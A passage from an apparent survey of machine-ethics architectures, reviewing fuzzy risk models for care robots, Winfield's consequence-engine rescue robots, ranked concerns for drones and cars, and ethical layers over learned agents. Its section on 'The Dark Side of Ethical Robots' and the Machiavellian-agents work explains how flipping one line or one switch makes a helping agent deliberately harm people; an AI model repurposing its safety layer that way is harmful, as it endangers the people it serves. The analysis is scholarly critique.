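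In the 2026 paper, a similar test, this time for accepting the refusal, fails at 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the low-risk rule's certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9, which gives 0.72 and passes the test. Their calculation also omits the action rule's factor, and including it gives 0.63, which still fails. More fundamentally, if developers raise a certainty factor because a test has failed, it no longer measures how confident anyone is in the rule.

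The 2026 version replaces the single referent with three, because experts can disagree for good reasons. One represents a patient advocate, one a clinician and one a hospital ethics board. Each has its own ranking of principles, tolerance of risk and required level of agreement. In a case with a risk of 63.1 percent, the model favours trying again now:

| Referent | Expected action | Agreement with model | Agreement required |
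|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Try later | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Clinician | Try now | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Ethics board | Try later | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The model fails all three comparisons, even the one with the clinician, who wants the same action. Dyoub and Lisi propose raising the certainty factors of both the try-now rule and the try-later rule. Their measure of agreement depends on how strongly the model supports the expected action, even if it supports another action more. Raising both factors therefore improves the model's agreement with both the advocate and the clinician, although the robot can do what only one of them wants.

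A model counts as valid if, in every case, it satisfies at least one referent. This sensibly avoids calling a defensible decision an error. However, a model could pass by satisfying the clinician every time, so the test does not resolve the dispute between the clinician and the patient advocate.

### What happened to the patient's autonomy

Dyoub and Lisi introduce the medicine case as a conflict between the patient's autonomy and her health, but the 2025 model has no input for autonomy. Its output doesn't depend on how firmly she refuses, whether she has thought about the side effects, or whether she has refused the same medicine every day for a month. The closest input is her mental condition, which might affect her capacity to decide, but the model uses it only to estimate physical harm.

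As a result, the robot accepts her refusal only when little is at stake, much as METHAD at first gave competent refusals too little weight. Asking again is much milder than forcing treatment on someone, though, and a second conversation may reveal that she misunderstood what the medicine was for. All three of the robot's actions leave the final decision with her. But no rule limits how often the robot may ask, so at high risk it still chooses "try again now" after the tenth refusal.

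The 2026 version does include autonomy, but as a label for rules. Developers label each rule with one or more principles. For each principle, the program adds up the strengths of the fired rules with that label and reports how much the principle contributed to the decision. The rules for low risk and for accepting a refusal are labeled "autonomy". If a patient with a mild illness refuses her medicine, the report will attribute the decision largely to autonomy, even though the rules fired because her illness was mild.

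The labels also allow a new check for rules that fire together despite having incompatible principles. Dyoub and Lisi treat autonomy and non-maleficence as incompatible and report no conflict. However, their check starts only from facts that are wholly true or wholly false, while fuzzy facts can be partly true and partly false. In the case with a risk of 63.1 percent, the agreement scores imply that the model supported trying later to degree 0.49 and trying now to degree 0.81. The medium-risk rule for trying later is labelled autonomy and the rule for trying now is labelled non-maleficence, so the model's own example very probably contains the conflict the check was meant to find.

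### Autonomy as one risk among three

Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi (2025), in *ff4ERA*, treat a violation of autonomy as a risk in its own right, alongside physical harm and loss of trust. The inputs for autonomy are the patient's competence, the clarity of her refusal and how insistent the robot is. The score for each risk is the product of its level, the certainty of the rule behind it, and a weight for its importance:

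| Risk | Level (percent) | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The weights come from comparing the risks in pairs. For simplicity, the researchers assume a single expert, who rates physical harm as moderately more important than autonomy and strongly more important than trust, and autonomy as moderately more important than trust. They calculate a consistency ratio of 0.69, far above the accepted limit of 0.10, and conclude that the expert may need to revise these judgements. The 0.69 is an arithmetic error. The published comparisons give a ratio of about 0.03, so the judgements are consistent.

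The risk to autonomy scores low because the rules have a gap. The patient's competence is 4 out of 10, which is mainly medium, and the robot's insistence is 7, which is partly high and not at all medium. No rule covers medium competence with high insistence. The only rule that fires sets the risk to autonomy to low if competence is low or the refusal is unclear, so the robot's insistence has no effect on the score.

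Filling the gap would not change the ranking. With these curves, the centroid can produce a level of at most 83.3 percent. Even with complete certainty, the worst possible violation of autonomy would therefore score 83.3 × 1 × 0.282 = 23.5, below the 28.25 for physical harm. In this case, the expert's weights rank harm above autonomy regardless of what the patient says or how hard the robot pushes.

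The scores also measure the risks of different actions. Accepting the refusal risks physical harm, while insisting risks loss of autonomy and trust. To choose an action, a robot would have to compare 28.25 with some combination of 4.57 and 4.95. The framework does not make this comparison, and the researchers were still working on a system that would make the decision.

They tested how the scores respond to changes in the inputs. As severity rises from low to medium, the score for physical harm falls before it rises again, because the medium-risk rule starts to fire and pulls the average down. This breaks their requirement that more of a risk factor should mean a higher score, and they suggest adjusting the curves to avoid it. Across the whole model, the expert's weights and the certainty factors had the most influence, so a hospital that bought better sensors would improve the less influential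 part of the calculation.

### Weights for facts, none for principles

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) does not rank the principles in advance. It represents moral reasoning as arguments that can attack one another, and treats ethical principles as assumptions that other arguments may defeat. The method gives weights to facts about the case but not to principles. It can use the grades from the fuzzy risk module of Dyoub and Lisi, who are among the paper's co-authors.

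Suppose the robot assumes a duty to defer to the patient and a duty to prevent harm. The duty to prevent harm yields an argument against deferring if the patient is severely ill and the medicine works. If the fact that the patient is severely ill has a weight of 8 and the fact that the medicine works has a weight of 5, the argument has a weight of 5, because an argument is only as strong as its weakest fact.

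The user then chooses an inconsistency budget, which limits how strong an attack they will disregard. The attack defeats the duty to defer if the budget is below 5, but with a budget of 5 or more the user can disregard it and keep both duties. If the designer also writes a rule that counts deference against preventing harm, the two duties defeat each other, and the program offers two solutions without using any of the budget. Baldi and colleagues want the program to disentangle such conflicts and leave people to resolve them.

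Their software sets the penalty for a solution at the weight of the strongest attack that the user disregards. Disregarding ten separate attacks of weight 5 therefore gives the same penalty as disregarding one. A user who cares about the number of attacks as well as their strength would prefer to add the weights, which would give a penalty of 50.

The designer still influences the outcome by specifying which duties can attack which. If only the duty to prevent harm can attack, the duty to defer is always at a disadvantage, even though neither duty has a weight. The method suits an adviser whose user has time to compare the solutions. A robot alone with a patient would need somebody to set the budget beforehand. In the example above, choosing 4 or 6 would decide whether the duty to defer to her survives.

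## Ethical layers that check or override a robot's ordinary controller

A moral assessment can affect a robot's behaviour only if the ethics module is connected to the robot's controller. Narayanan's 2023 review describes three ways to connect them.

With zero coupling, the module assesses the robot's actions but cannot change them. Engineers can study the assessments later and correct the controller, which may prevent future accidents.

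With parallel coupling, the controller and the ethics module each produce an output, and the robot acts on some combination of the two. This can prevent harm if the ethics module's output carries enough weight. But some outputs can't sensibly be averaged. For example, if the controller steers left around a child and the ethics module steers right, averaging the two sends the robot straight at the child.

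With serial coupling, the controller's output goes to the ethics module, which must approve every action and can therefore stop any that it classifies as wrong. However, a fault that made the module reject everything would paralyse the robot, which is dangerous in a car on a motorway. A module that can only approve or reject actions also can't make the robot rescue anyone unless the controller proposes a rescue. For this reason, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that an ethical layer should also generate actions.

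### Two robots heading for a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, start from a robot and a human who are both approaching a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each action open to it and rates the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
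| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which stops her from reaching the hole.

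The researchers tested the idea with a virtual hole 60 cm square and small wheeled robots, one of which played the human. Every half second, the ethical robot's software simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. On its own, the ethical robot always avoided the hole. When the "human" robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot intercepted it in every run.

They then added a second "human", so that two robots were heading for the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account of the work, gives the results of 33 runs:

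| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| None | 14 | 42% |

The ethical robot had enough time to rescue one of them. But the two rescues scored almost the same, so small changes in position kept switching which one ranked higher. The robot would set off towards one, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The successful runs depended on chance differences in timing, which sometimes led the ethical robot to detect one robot's danger first.

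Winfield's team left out a rule for choosing which of the two to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. However, the robot could avoid dithering without judging who matters more. It could pick one at random and switch only if the other rescue became much better.

Each half-second choice was reasonable by its own score, and the failure appeared only in the sequence. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) similarly criticises ethical governors and consequence engines in general for judging only single actions or short plans. It proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable.

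In a later experiment, described in *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) sent two "humans" towards two separate dangers at different speeds. They thought it would be reasonable for the robot to stop the one closest to danger first and then try to save the other. They had not foreseen that it would instead consistently save the slower one, who was further from danger. The robot's software chose the single action with the highest combined safety score for the two humans, and did not evaluate carrying out one rescue after the other.

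### Simulating and scoring each action

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built a fuller ethical layer for NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. They based its rules on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which they chose as a convenient test and do not endorse as ethics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

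A second NAO played the human. The arena had two marked locations, and the researchers could designate either as dangerous. About once a second, the software went through four steps:

1. It inferred the human's destination from the direction of their gaze and listed up to five places where the robot could go: the two marked locations and three points along the human's path.
2. It simulated each option, assuming that both would walk in straight lines and stop if they came within 50 cm of each other.
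3. It scored the predicted outcome of each option.
4. If the best score was far enough ahead, it replaced the robot's current destination with the best one.

The score begins with a safety value for the human and another for the robot:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. Safety is 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.50 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. A separate value for obedience is 1 if the robot follows an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. The software combines these as follows:

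- If the human's safety is above 0.75, score = robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience.
- If the human's safety is 0.75 or below, score = human's safety.

The researchers ran four experiments, with the same code throughout. These are the scores that the formula gives for the main options:

| Situation | What the robot did | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own goal is dangerous | Went to the safe location | 1.00 | Continue to the goal | 0.08 |
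| Human orders robot into danger | Obeyed | 0.83 | Go to the safe location | 0.25 |
| Human walks towards danger | Intercepted the human | Up to 1.00 | Continue to its own goal | 0.08 |
| Human walks towards danger after ordering the robot elsewhere | Intercepted, then obeyed | Up to 0.25 | Obey at once | 0.08 |

In all four situations the robot behaved as Asimov's laws require. In the third, it went closer to the danger than the human did.

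The last result does not fit the published description. To avoid needless switching, the layer is supposed to intervene only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Intercepting the human against orders scores at most 0.17 higher than obeying, so the robot should have carried on and let the human walk into danger. The code may have compared the best option with the worst, as the 2016 version did, which could explain the rescue.

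### Whether the score keeps the laws in order

Asimov's laws form a strict ranking, and the weights are large enough to reproduce it for the two lower laws. Obeying an order instead of disobeying it changes the score by 1.5 points, while the robot's own safety always changes it by less than 1, so danger to the robot never outweighs an order.

The law that should come first has no such protection. Suppose the human has ordered the robot elsewhere and is about to stop 25 cm from the danger. Letting this happen scores 0.50, but a rescue against orders scores at most 0.25, so the robot obeys. It also obeys if the human will stop anywhere between about 14 and 36 cm from the danger, although the formula treats all those distances as unsafe.

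Doing nothing can score higher than a rescue even when the human is walking right into the danger, because the robot's orders and its own safety can together outweigh the human's safety. A rescue against orders that would leave the robot 30 cm from the danger scores 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13, while letting the human come to harm scores 0.08.

Vanderelst and Winfield write that the robot considers its own safety only if doing so causes neither harm nor disobedience. Their formula does not guarantee this in these cases, so it only approximates the laws. Subtracting 2 from the score of every option that leaves the human unsafe would fix the ranking, because those options would then score at most −1.25, while the worst option that keeps the human safe would score −0.67.

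The laws are worded as duties, but the software tests them mostly by predicting where the human and the robot will end up. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes the earlier robot's ethics as consequentialist and says this approach is practical because a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological or virtue ethics. The human in these experiments cannot refuse a rescue. The robot would treat someone who knew about the danger and had a good reason to approach it the same as someone who had not noticed it.

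### Explicit rules and a formal check

Bremner and colleagues replaced the single score with explicit comparisons. If every task from the ordinary controller would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept them. The decision module then compares the tasks two at a time:

1. It prefers the task that keeps the human further from danger.
2. If neither task puts the human too close, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to the goal a human has set.
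3. If both tasks are good enough on that count too, it prefers the one that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If the tasks are still tied, it prefers a shorter walk when danger is close, and otherwise the task that gives the robot more time to wait at the interception point.

An order can therefore never outweigh human safety, and the case of the human who stops 25 cm from danger is no longer a problem. The module stores facts such as "danger is close" as explicit beliefs, and a recorder called an ethical black box logs the beliefs, the rules that fired and the result of every comparison. An investigator can read why the robot chose one task over another instead of interpreting a number.

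As in the curtain example, the designer still has to set the thresholds. In most of the tests, "too close" meant within 1.5 metres of the danger. Beyond that, extra distance between the human and the danger made no difference.

The researchers repeated the four NAO experiments and added a fifth, in which they enabled the tie-breaking rules and reduced the threshold to 1 metre. They report one demonstration of each experiment, which they describe as representative. The robot followed the laws every time. In the fifth experiment it stopped the human much closer to the danger, because a later interception point gave it more time to wait. The extra time made the interception more accurate, so the change was a trade-off between keeping the human far from the danger and intercepting them accurately.

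They also verified the decision module with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a simplified model of the software. The checker gave the module every combination of beliefs and comparison results, and confirmed that its choices always respected the three laws. With two tasks to choose from, checking each law took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. After they excluded inconsistent inputs, such as task A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, each check took about three days and covered 1.7 million states.

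This is much stronger evidence than a handful of demonstrations, but it covers only part of the robot:

- The checker takes the predictions as given. If the simulation wrongly predicts that the human will turn away, the module can reason perfectly and still let them walk into danger.
- The module can only pick the best task on its list. If the planner has missed a better one, the verification does not reveal it.
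- The largest check covered three tasks, while the robot chose among five in the rescue experiments. A new error is unlikely to appear only with five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but the check does not exclude it.
- The formula has to express the law correctly. The printed formula for the first law seems to have its two tasks the wrong way round, so that it literally says the chosen task is never the safer one for the human. This is probably a misprint, because a correct module would have failed that check.

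### Changing one line

The same machinery can also work against the human. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had a human, again played by a NAO, choose between two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. The robot assistant knew which. It could do nothing, point to a button, or go to one itself. The researchers changed a single line of code, the one that sets the score:

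| Version | Score | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Human's outcome | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | Robot's outcome | Goes there itself and blocks the human | Goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's outcome | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

To help someone, the robot needs to predict what they will do and know what is good for them. Both abilities are equally useful for harming them, and adding a minus sign is enough to make the robot aggressive.

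Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who change the settings, and above all hackers who could turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons. Encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server would help, but they doubt either measure would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into driverless cars at all.

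Their argument is weaker for machines that need the same abilities even without an ethical layer. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, so an attacker who could rewrite its software might reverse an ordinary collision-avoidance score instead. Still, a separate layer puts the values in one place, which is convenient for attackers as well as inspectors. A model checker could catch a reversed comparison before the robot leaves the factory, but not one that somebody introduces later.

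### Moral modules above learned agents

More recent designs put similar modules around trained agents. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), a moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, a decision module picks a useful action among them, and a guard checks the choice. One example is a therapy chatbot that proposes to phone a number to report foreseeable self-harm. The guard is needed because a partly learned decision module may not respect the moral module's limits. Firm guarantees are difficult or impossible, according to the paper.

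*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) also uses serial coupling. Its enforcer intercepts an agent's plan before the plan takes effect and checks it against principles the user has selected and a basic set that users cannot switch off. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with symbolic rules and an override for robots that handle objects.

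Other researchers put moral reasoning inside the agent. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that rewarding an agent for good outcomes tends to build in consequentialism, so it instead gives the agent moral reasons that it can rank when they conflict. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds utilitarian and deontological principles into an agent's planning so that the agent can depart from an assigned task partway through, although the two kinds of principle may conflict on when it should.

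*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses parallel coupling and shows its drawbacks. The agents had learned by trial and error to score as many points as possible in text-based adventure games where players can lie, steal and kill. Separate classifiers, trained on other games, estimated whether each available action involved a particular violation, such as killing. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 89 percent.

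The method turns the classifiers' estimates into probabilities that favour the less harmful actions, then mixes these with the agent's own probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_moral(a)

Here π(a) is the final probability of action *a*. At α = 0 the agent acts as trained, and at α = 1 only the classifiers count. Nobody has to retrain the agent to change the balance. The researchers compared several agents on ten games, setting the violations of an agent that acts at random to 100:

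| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifiers only (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with penalties for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |

The equal mix removes the extra violations the agent had learned, but also almost half of its points. An older method, which penalises harmful actions during training, keeps 93 percent of the points and has only slightly more violations overall. The new method does better against specific violations such as deception. The overall violation figure falls so little, even at α = 1, partly because it is an average across the mixed agents, each of which was steered away from one kind of violation.

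The method has a switch for each violation that determines whether the agent should avoid it or seek it out, so changing one setting reverses the effect, as in the experiment with the two buttons. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as a way to undo earlier training whose goals turn out to be undesirable, but it would work equally well for someone who wanted a more violent agent.

The mixture also has no veto. Suppose a guard blocks the way, and the agent can kill the guard, lie to him or turn back. In this invented example, the classifiers are practically certain which actions involve killing or lying, and α is 0.5:

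| Action | Agent alone | With a classifier against killing | With classifiers against killing and lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.525 |
| Lie to the guard | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.200 |
| Turn back | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

With one classifier, killing the guard is still the most likely action. Adding the second makes it more likely, although the objection to killing still applies. The method averages the classifiers' probabilities with equal weight, so killing the guard is rated higher because it isn't a lie.

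## Ranking assessments instead of averaging them

Designers who don't want one objection to weaken another can rank the assessments instead of averaging them. Under a lexical order, a controller compares actions on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only to sort words that share the first. If not killing comes first and not lying second, the controller immediately rejects killing the guard, however many points it would earn.

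### Moral actions and rightful actions

Cointe and colleagues divide judgement into stages. Their agent first works out what it believes and wants, then which actions it desires and which it can perform. A goodness process then decides which actions are moral. It uses value supports, which link an action in a given situation to a value (giving to a poor person supports generosity), and moral rules, which attach a verdict to an action or a value (killing a human is immoral). Finally, a rightness process applies a set of ethical principles, each returning true or false for every action, and uses a ranking of the principles to determine the rightful actions.

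Their example adapts a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant. A man is hiding from a murderer in a house. The murderer asks the host where the man is and threatens to kill the host for not cooperating. The host's moral rules are to prevent murder and not to lie, and the host also wants to avoid trouble. According to *Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents* (Bonnet, 2016), telling the truth satisfies the rule against lying and the desire to avoid trouble, lying satisfies the rule to prevent murder, and refusing to answer satisfies both rules.

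The host ranks three principles. The highest is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad side effect if the act itself is not bad, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good effect, and the reason is serious enough. The second is to avoid whatever a moral rule forbids. The third is to do anything possible that a moral rule or a desire supports.

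| Action | Double effect | Avoid the forbidden | Do what a rule or desire supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Telling the truth and refusing are tied on the highest principle. The second principle breaks the tie in favor of refusing, which makes it the rightful action. Without the tie-break, the agent would face a dilemma.

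The example doesn't test the ranking, though, because refusing satisfies all three principles and would win in any order. If the murderer would not accept a refusal, the agent could only tell the truth or lie, and the truth would also win in any order. The agent would then give the man away, which is the conclusion Constant objected to in Kant's position. The truth's win depends on its "yes" under double effect, which Cointe and colleagues supply without deriving. If that entry were "no", the truth and the lie would tie.

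The order does matter in their working program, whose agent is Robin Hood. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he considers it moral to be generous to the poor. No available action is both moral and desired, so nothing satisfies his highest principle. His second principle favours duty, and the only action that satisfies it is giving to Paul, the one poor character. If Robin ranked the third principle, which favours desire, above the second, the program would return three equally rightful actions: stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian.

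Keeping the stages separate also helps an agent judge others. Robin judges Little John unethical for giving to Peter, who isn't poor as far as Robin knows. Little John believes Peter is poor, and when Robin repeats the judgement using Little John's beliefs, the verdict changes to ethical. A single merged score would not show whether the two disagreed about the facts or about morality.

### Choosing a plan when every plan breaks a rule

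In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues apply a ranking to unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no such plan is available, or all have failed, a planner generates new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. Every concern has a severity for the current phase of flight.

To compare two plans, the aircraft looks at the most severe concern each one violates and prefers the plan whose worst violation is less severe. If these are equally severe, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that level, and if the numbers match, it moves down a level. In one test case, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

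| Landing place | Severity of each violation | Sum of severities |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 | 7 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 | 6 |

Landing in the field with people risks the worst violation, a collision with a person. The other two plans both risk damaging critical infrastructure, which has a severity of 4, but landing in the field with power lines also involves a violation at level 3. The aircraft therefore lands on the road.

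Adding the severities would also select the road. But if the road were closed, adding would send the aircraft into the field with people, because the field's total is 7 and the power lines' total is 10. The ranking would send it towards the power lines, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more severe one.

In another case, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft (severity 1) and to the runway lights (2), turning right risks damage to the aircraft and hitting a worker (3), and continuing straight risks hitting a manned aircraft (4). The aircraft turns left. The printed code numbers the severities the other way round, with 1 for hitting the manned aircraft and 4 for damage to its own. If the program applied the published comparison to those numbers, it would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. The reversed numbers are probably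 a slip, but such a slip is easy to make, and ranking does not protect against it.

Dennis and colleagues also tested an encounter with an intruder that keeps matching the aircraft's turns. A model checker explored the ways the plans could succeed or fail, and confirmed that whenever the aircraft violated a concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as severe. Checking each property took less than half a minute and covered 54 states.

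The comparison ignores how badly a plan violates a concern, so a scratched wing counts the same as a wrecked aircraft. It also ignores how likely the violation is. The designers assume that only one phase of flight applies at a time, because two overlapping rankings might leave some pairs of concerns unranked.

### The deontic filter

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, place a ranking of moral principles in front of an ordinary decision procedure. They imagine a hospital robot that looks after three patients and has to choose between answering a request and recharging its battery. Its deontic filter removes impermissible options:

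- If the request is urgent, the robot must answer it.
- If the request is not urgent and the robot lacks the energy to deal with it and return to the charger, it must recharge.
- Otherwise, it may do either.

The robot then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility, breaking ties at random. If several principles apply, only those in the highest-ranked group count, and an option must be permissible under all of them. When no option passes, the robot faces a true moral dilemma, and Baum and colleagues leave open what it should do. GRACE, the 2026 design that places a moral module above a learned agent, also filters options before optimising.

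Baum and colleagues considered having a robot decide by utility alone. Suppose a patient needs resuscitation now, but if the robot helps, it will run out of power and miss several later emergencies. Charging first could have higher expected utility, yet they think the robot should help the patient. They add that people who saw it turn away would not trust it.

However, the filter needs to know how urgent each request is, and the designers hide this from the robot because patients might otherwise mark every request as urgent. The robot has only probabilities, so the researchers replace the filter with a sum. Each principle supports an option with a force equal to the principle's relevance multiplied by the probability that it applies. The robot adds up the forces for each option, adds the option's expected utility, and picks the option with the highest total.

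Suppose a request is either for resuscitation or for something minor that the robot lacks the energy to do. The principle about urgent requests has a relevance of 10 and the one about charging has a relevance of 1, with equal expected utilities. If the chance of an emergency is 5 percent, answering scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 and charging scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the robot leaves to charge. It answers only if the chance is above about 9 percent. Raising the relevance of the urgent-request principle to 100 lowers this cut-off to about 1 percent. Any finite relevance leaves some cut-off, and an infinite one would make the robot answer every request that had any chance of being urgent.

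Baum and colleagues accept that this version cannot guarantee a rescue attempt. They prefer it partly because a strict filter would reject an excellent option whose moral case was only negligibly weaker. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons, they would still let the filter override everything else, even if the machine sometimes had to stop.

### Five theories for one car

Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, adapts the ranked concerns of Dennis and colleagues to cars. The owner selects an ethical theory on the dashboard screen, and the car consults it only when it can't avoid a crash. Eight concerns appear in all the rankings, but the theories order the first four differently:

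| Theory | Order of the first four concerns |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Fewest people harmed; least damage to any person; passengers and people outside equally |
| Distributive justice | Least damage to any person; fewest people harmed; passengers and people outside equally |
| Kantian ethics | People outside; fewest people harmed; passengers; least damage to any person |
| Altruism | People outside; passengers; fewest people harmed; least damage to any person |
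| Ethical egoism | Passengers; people outside; fewest people harmed; least damage to any person |

Under every theory, vehicles with passengers come next, then children or incapacitated people inside the car, then animals, then objects. An earlier version, *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020), had a sixth, deontological ranking. It moved children and incapacitated passengers up to the same level as people outside the car, on the grounds that children, unlike healthy adults, do not accept the risk of travelling.

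In the simulations, the five theories produced only two patterns of behaviour:

| Situation | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Free lane on the left | Turn left | Turn left |
| Pedestrians ahead and to the right, oncoming lorry on the left | Hit one pedestrian | Turn left and crash |
| One passenger, two pedestrians | Hit a parked car | Hit a parked car |
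| Two passengers, one pedestrian | Hit the pedestrian | Hit a parked car |

Millan Blanquel attributes the similarity partly to the car having few manoeuvres to choose from. The egoist car also can't legally put its passengers first when more people are outside it than inside, which explains the third row.

The utilitarian result in the last row is hard to defend. The program gives two passengers priority over one pedestrian because they are the larger group, although hitting a parked car may not injure them at all. By its own severity scores, which come from US crash statistics, hitting a pedestrian (0.17) is far worse than hitting a parked car (0.012). A utilitarian would compare the harm each manoeuvre is likely to do before deciding whom to protect.

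The program uses a separate algorithm for each theory rather than applying the rankings directly. Most of the difficult choices rely on a severity score, which is the sum of a number for how dangerous the type of crash is and a number for what the car can't avoid. Under distributive justice, the published algorithm multiplies this score by the number of people affected, but in the simulation logs the two are added.

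Multiplying the number of people harmed by the severity of the harm can select a different manoeuvre than adding the two. Suppose one manoeuvre harms one person with a severity of 0.5 and another harms two people with a severity of 0.2 each. Multiplying gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the car takes the second manoeuvre, as the ranking requires. Adding gives 1.5 and 2.2, so the car takes the first. Adding makes the number of people the main criterion, which is the utilitarian ranking.

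Millan Blanquel and colleagues defend letting the owner choose the theory because ethical views vary between people and countries. They cite the objection that most owners would choose the selfish setting and leave everyone worse off. Their defence does not address the further problem that pedestrians have no say in which theory an approaching car follows.

### Constraints and costs in vehicle control

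Cars often steer by model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out only the first part. It looks for the lowest-cost plan that satisfies its constraints. Thornton and colleagues' 2017 article on ethical considerations in automated vehicle control connects this method to moral theory by treating duties as constraints and effects as costs. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) draws the same contrast between limits on behaviour and a utility to maximise. It cites Sven Ove Hansson's example of radiation protection, in which planners seek the best overall result without letting anyone exceed an individual dose limit.

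Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line. Each second of waiting adds 1 penalty point, and passing adds 5 for the extra risk. If the line is a constraint, the car waits however long it takes. If crossing the line instead adds 50 points, the car crosses whenever it expects to wait more than 55 seconds.

A constraint can leave the controller with no permissible plan, for instance if a child runs into the road and the car can neither stop in time nor stay in its lane without hitting them. Engineers often handle this by allowing violations but giving them a very large penalty. But other considerations can then outweigh the duty again. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the car would still cross the line to avoid a three-hour wait.

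A controller can also rank the costs by importance, find the plans that do best on the first, and use the next to choose among those. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) cites an ethical driving controller of this kind. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), which cites Thornton and colleagues, instead evaluates a car's trajectories by how well they fit human reasons.

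### Rewards for keeping rules and for doing good

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which policy, or way of acting, earns the most reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes how Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) give the agent three rewards: one for its own task, a normative reward that penalises breaches of requirements, and an evaluative reward that favours praiseworthy actions. The last two form the ethical objective. The researchers then combine all three into one reward, with weights that guarantee any policy the agent finds optimal is also ethically optimal. They call this an ethical embedding.

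A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a ranking if the ethical weight is large enough. Here is an invented example with three policies, where each total is the task reward plus *w* times the ethical reward:

| Policy | Task | Ethical | Total at *w* = 1 | Total at *w* = 3 | Total at *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks rules to work faster | 10 | −2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Keeps the rules | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
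| Keeps the rules and helps people | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

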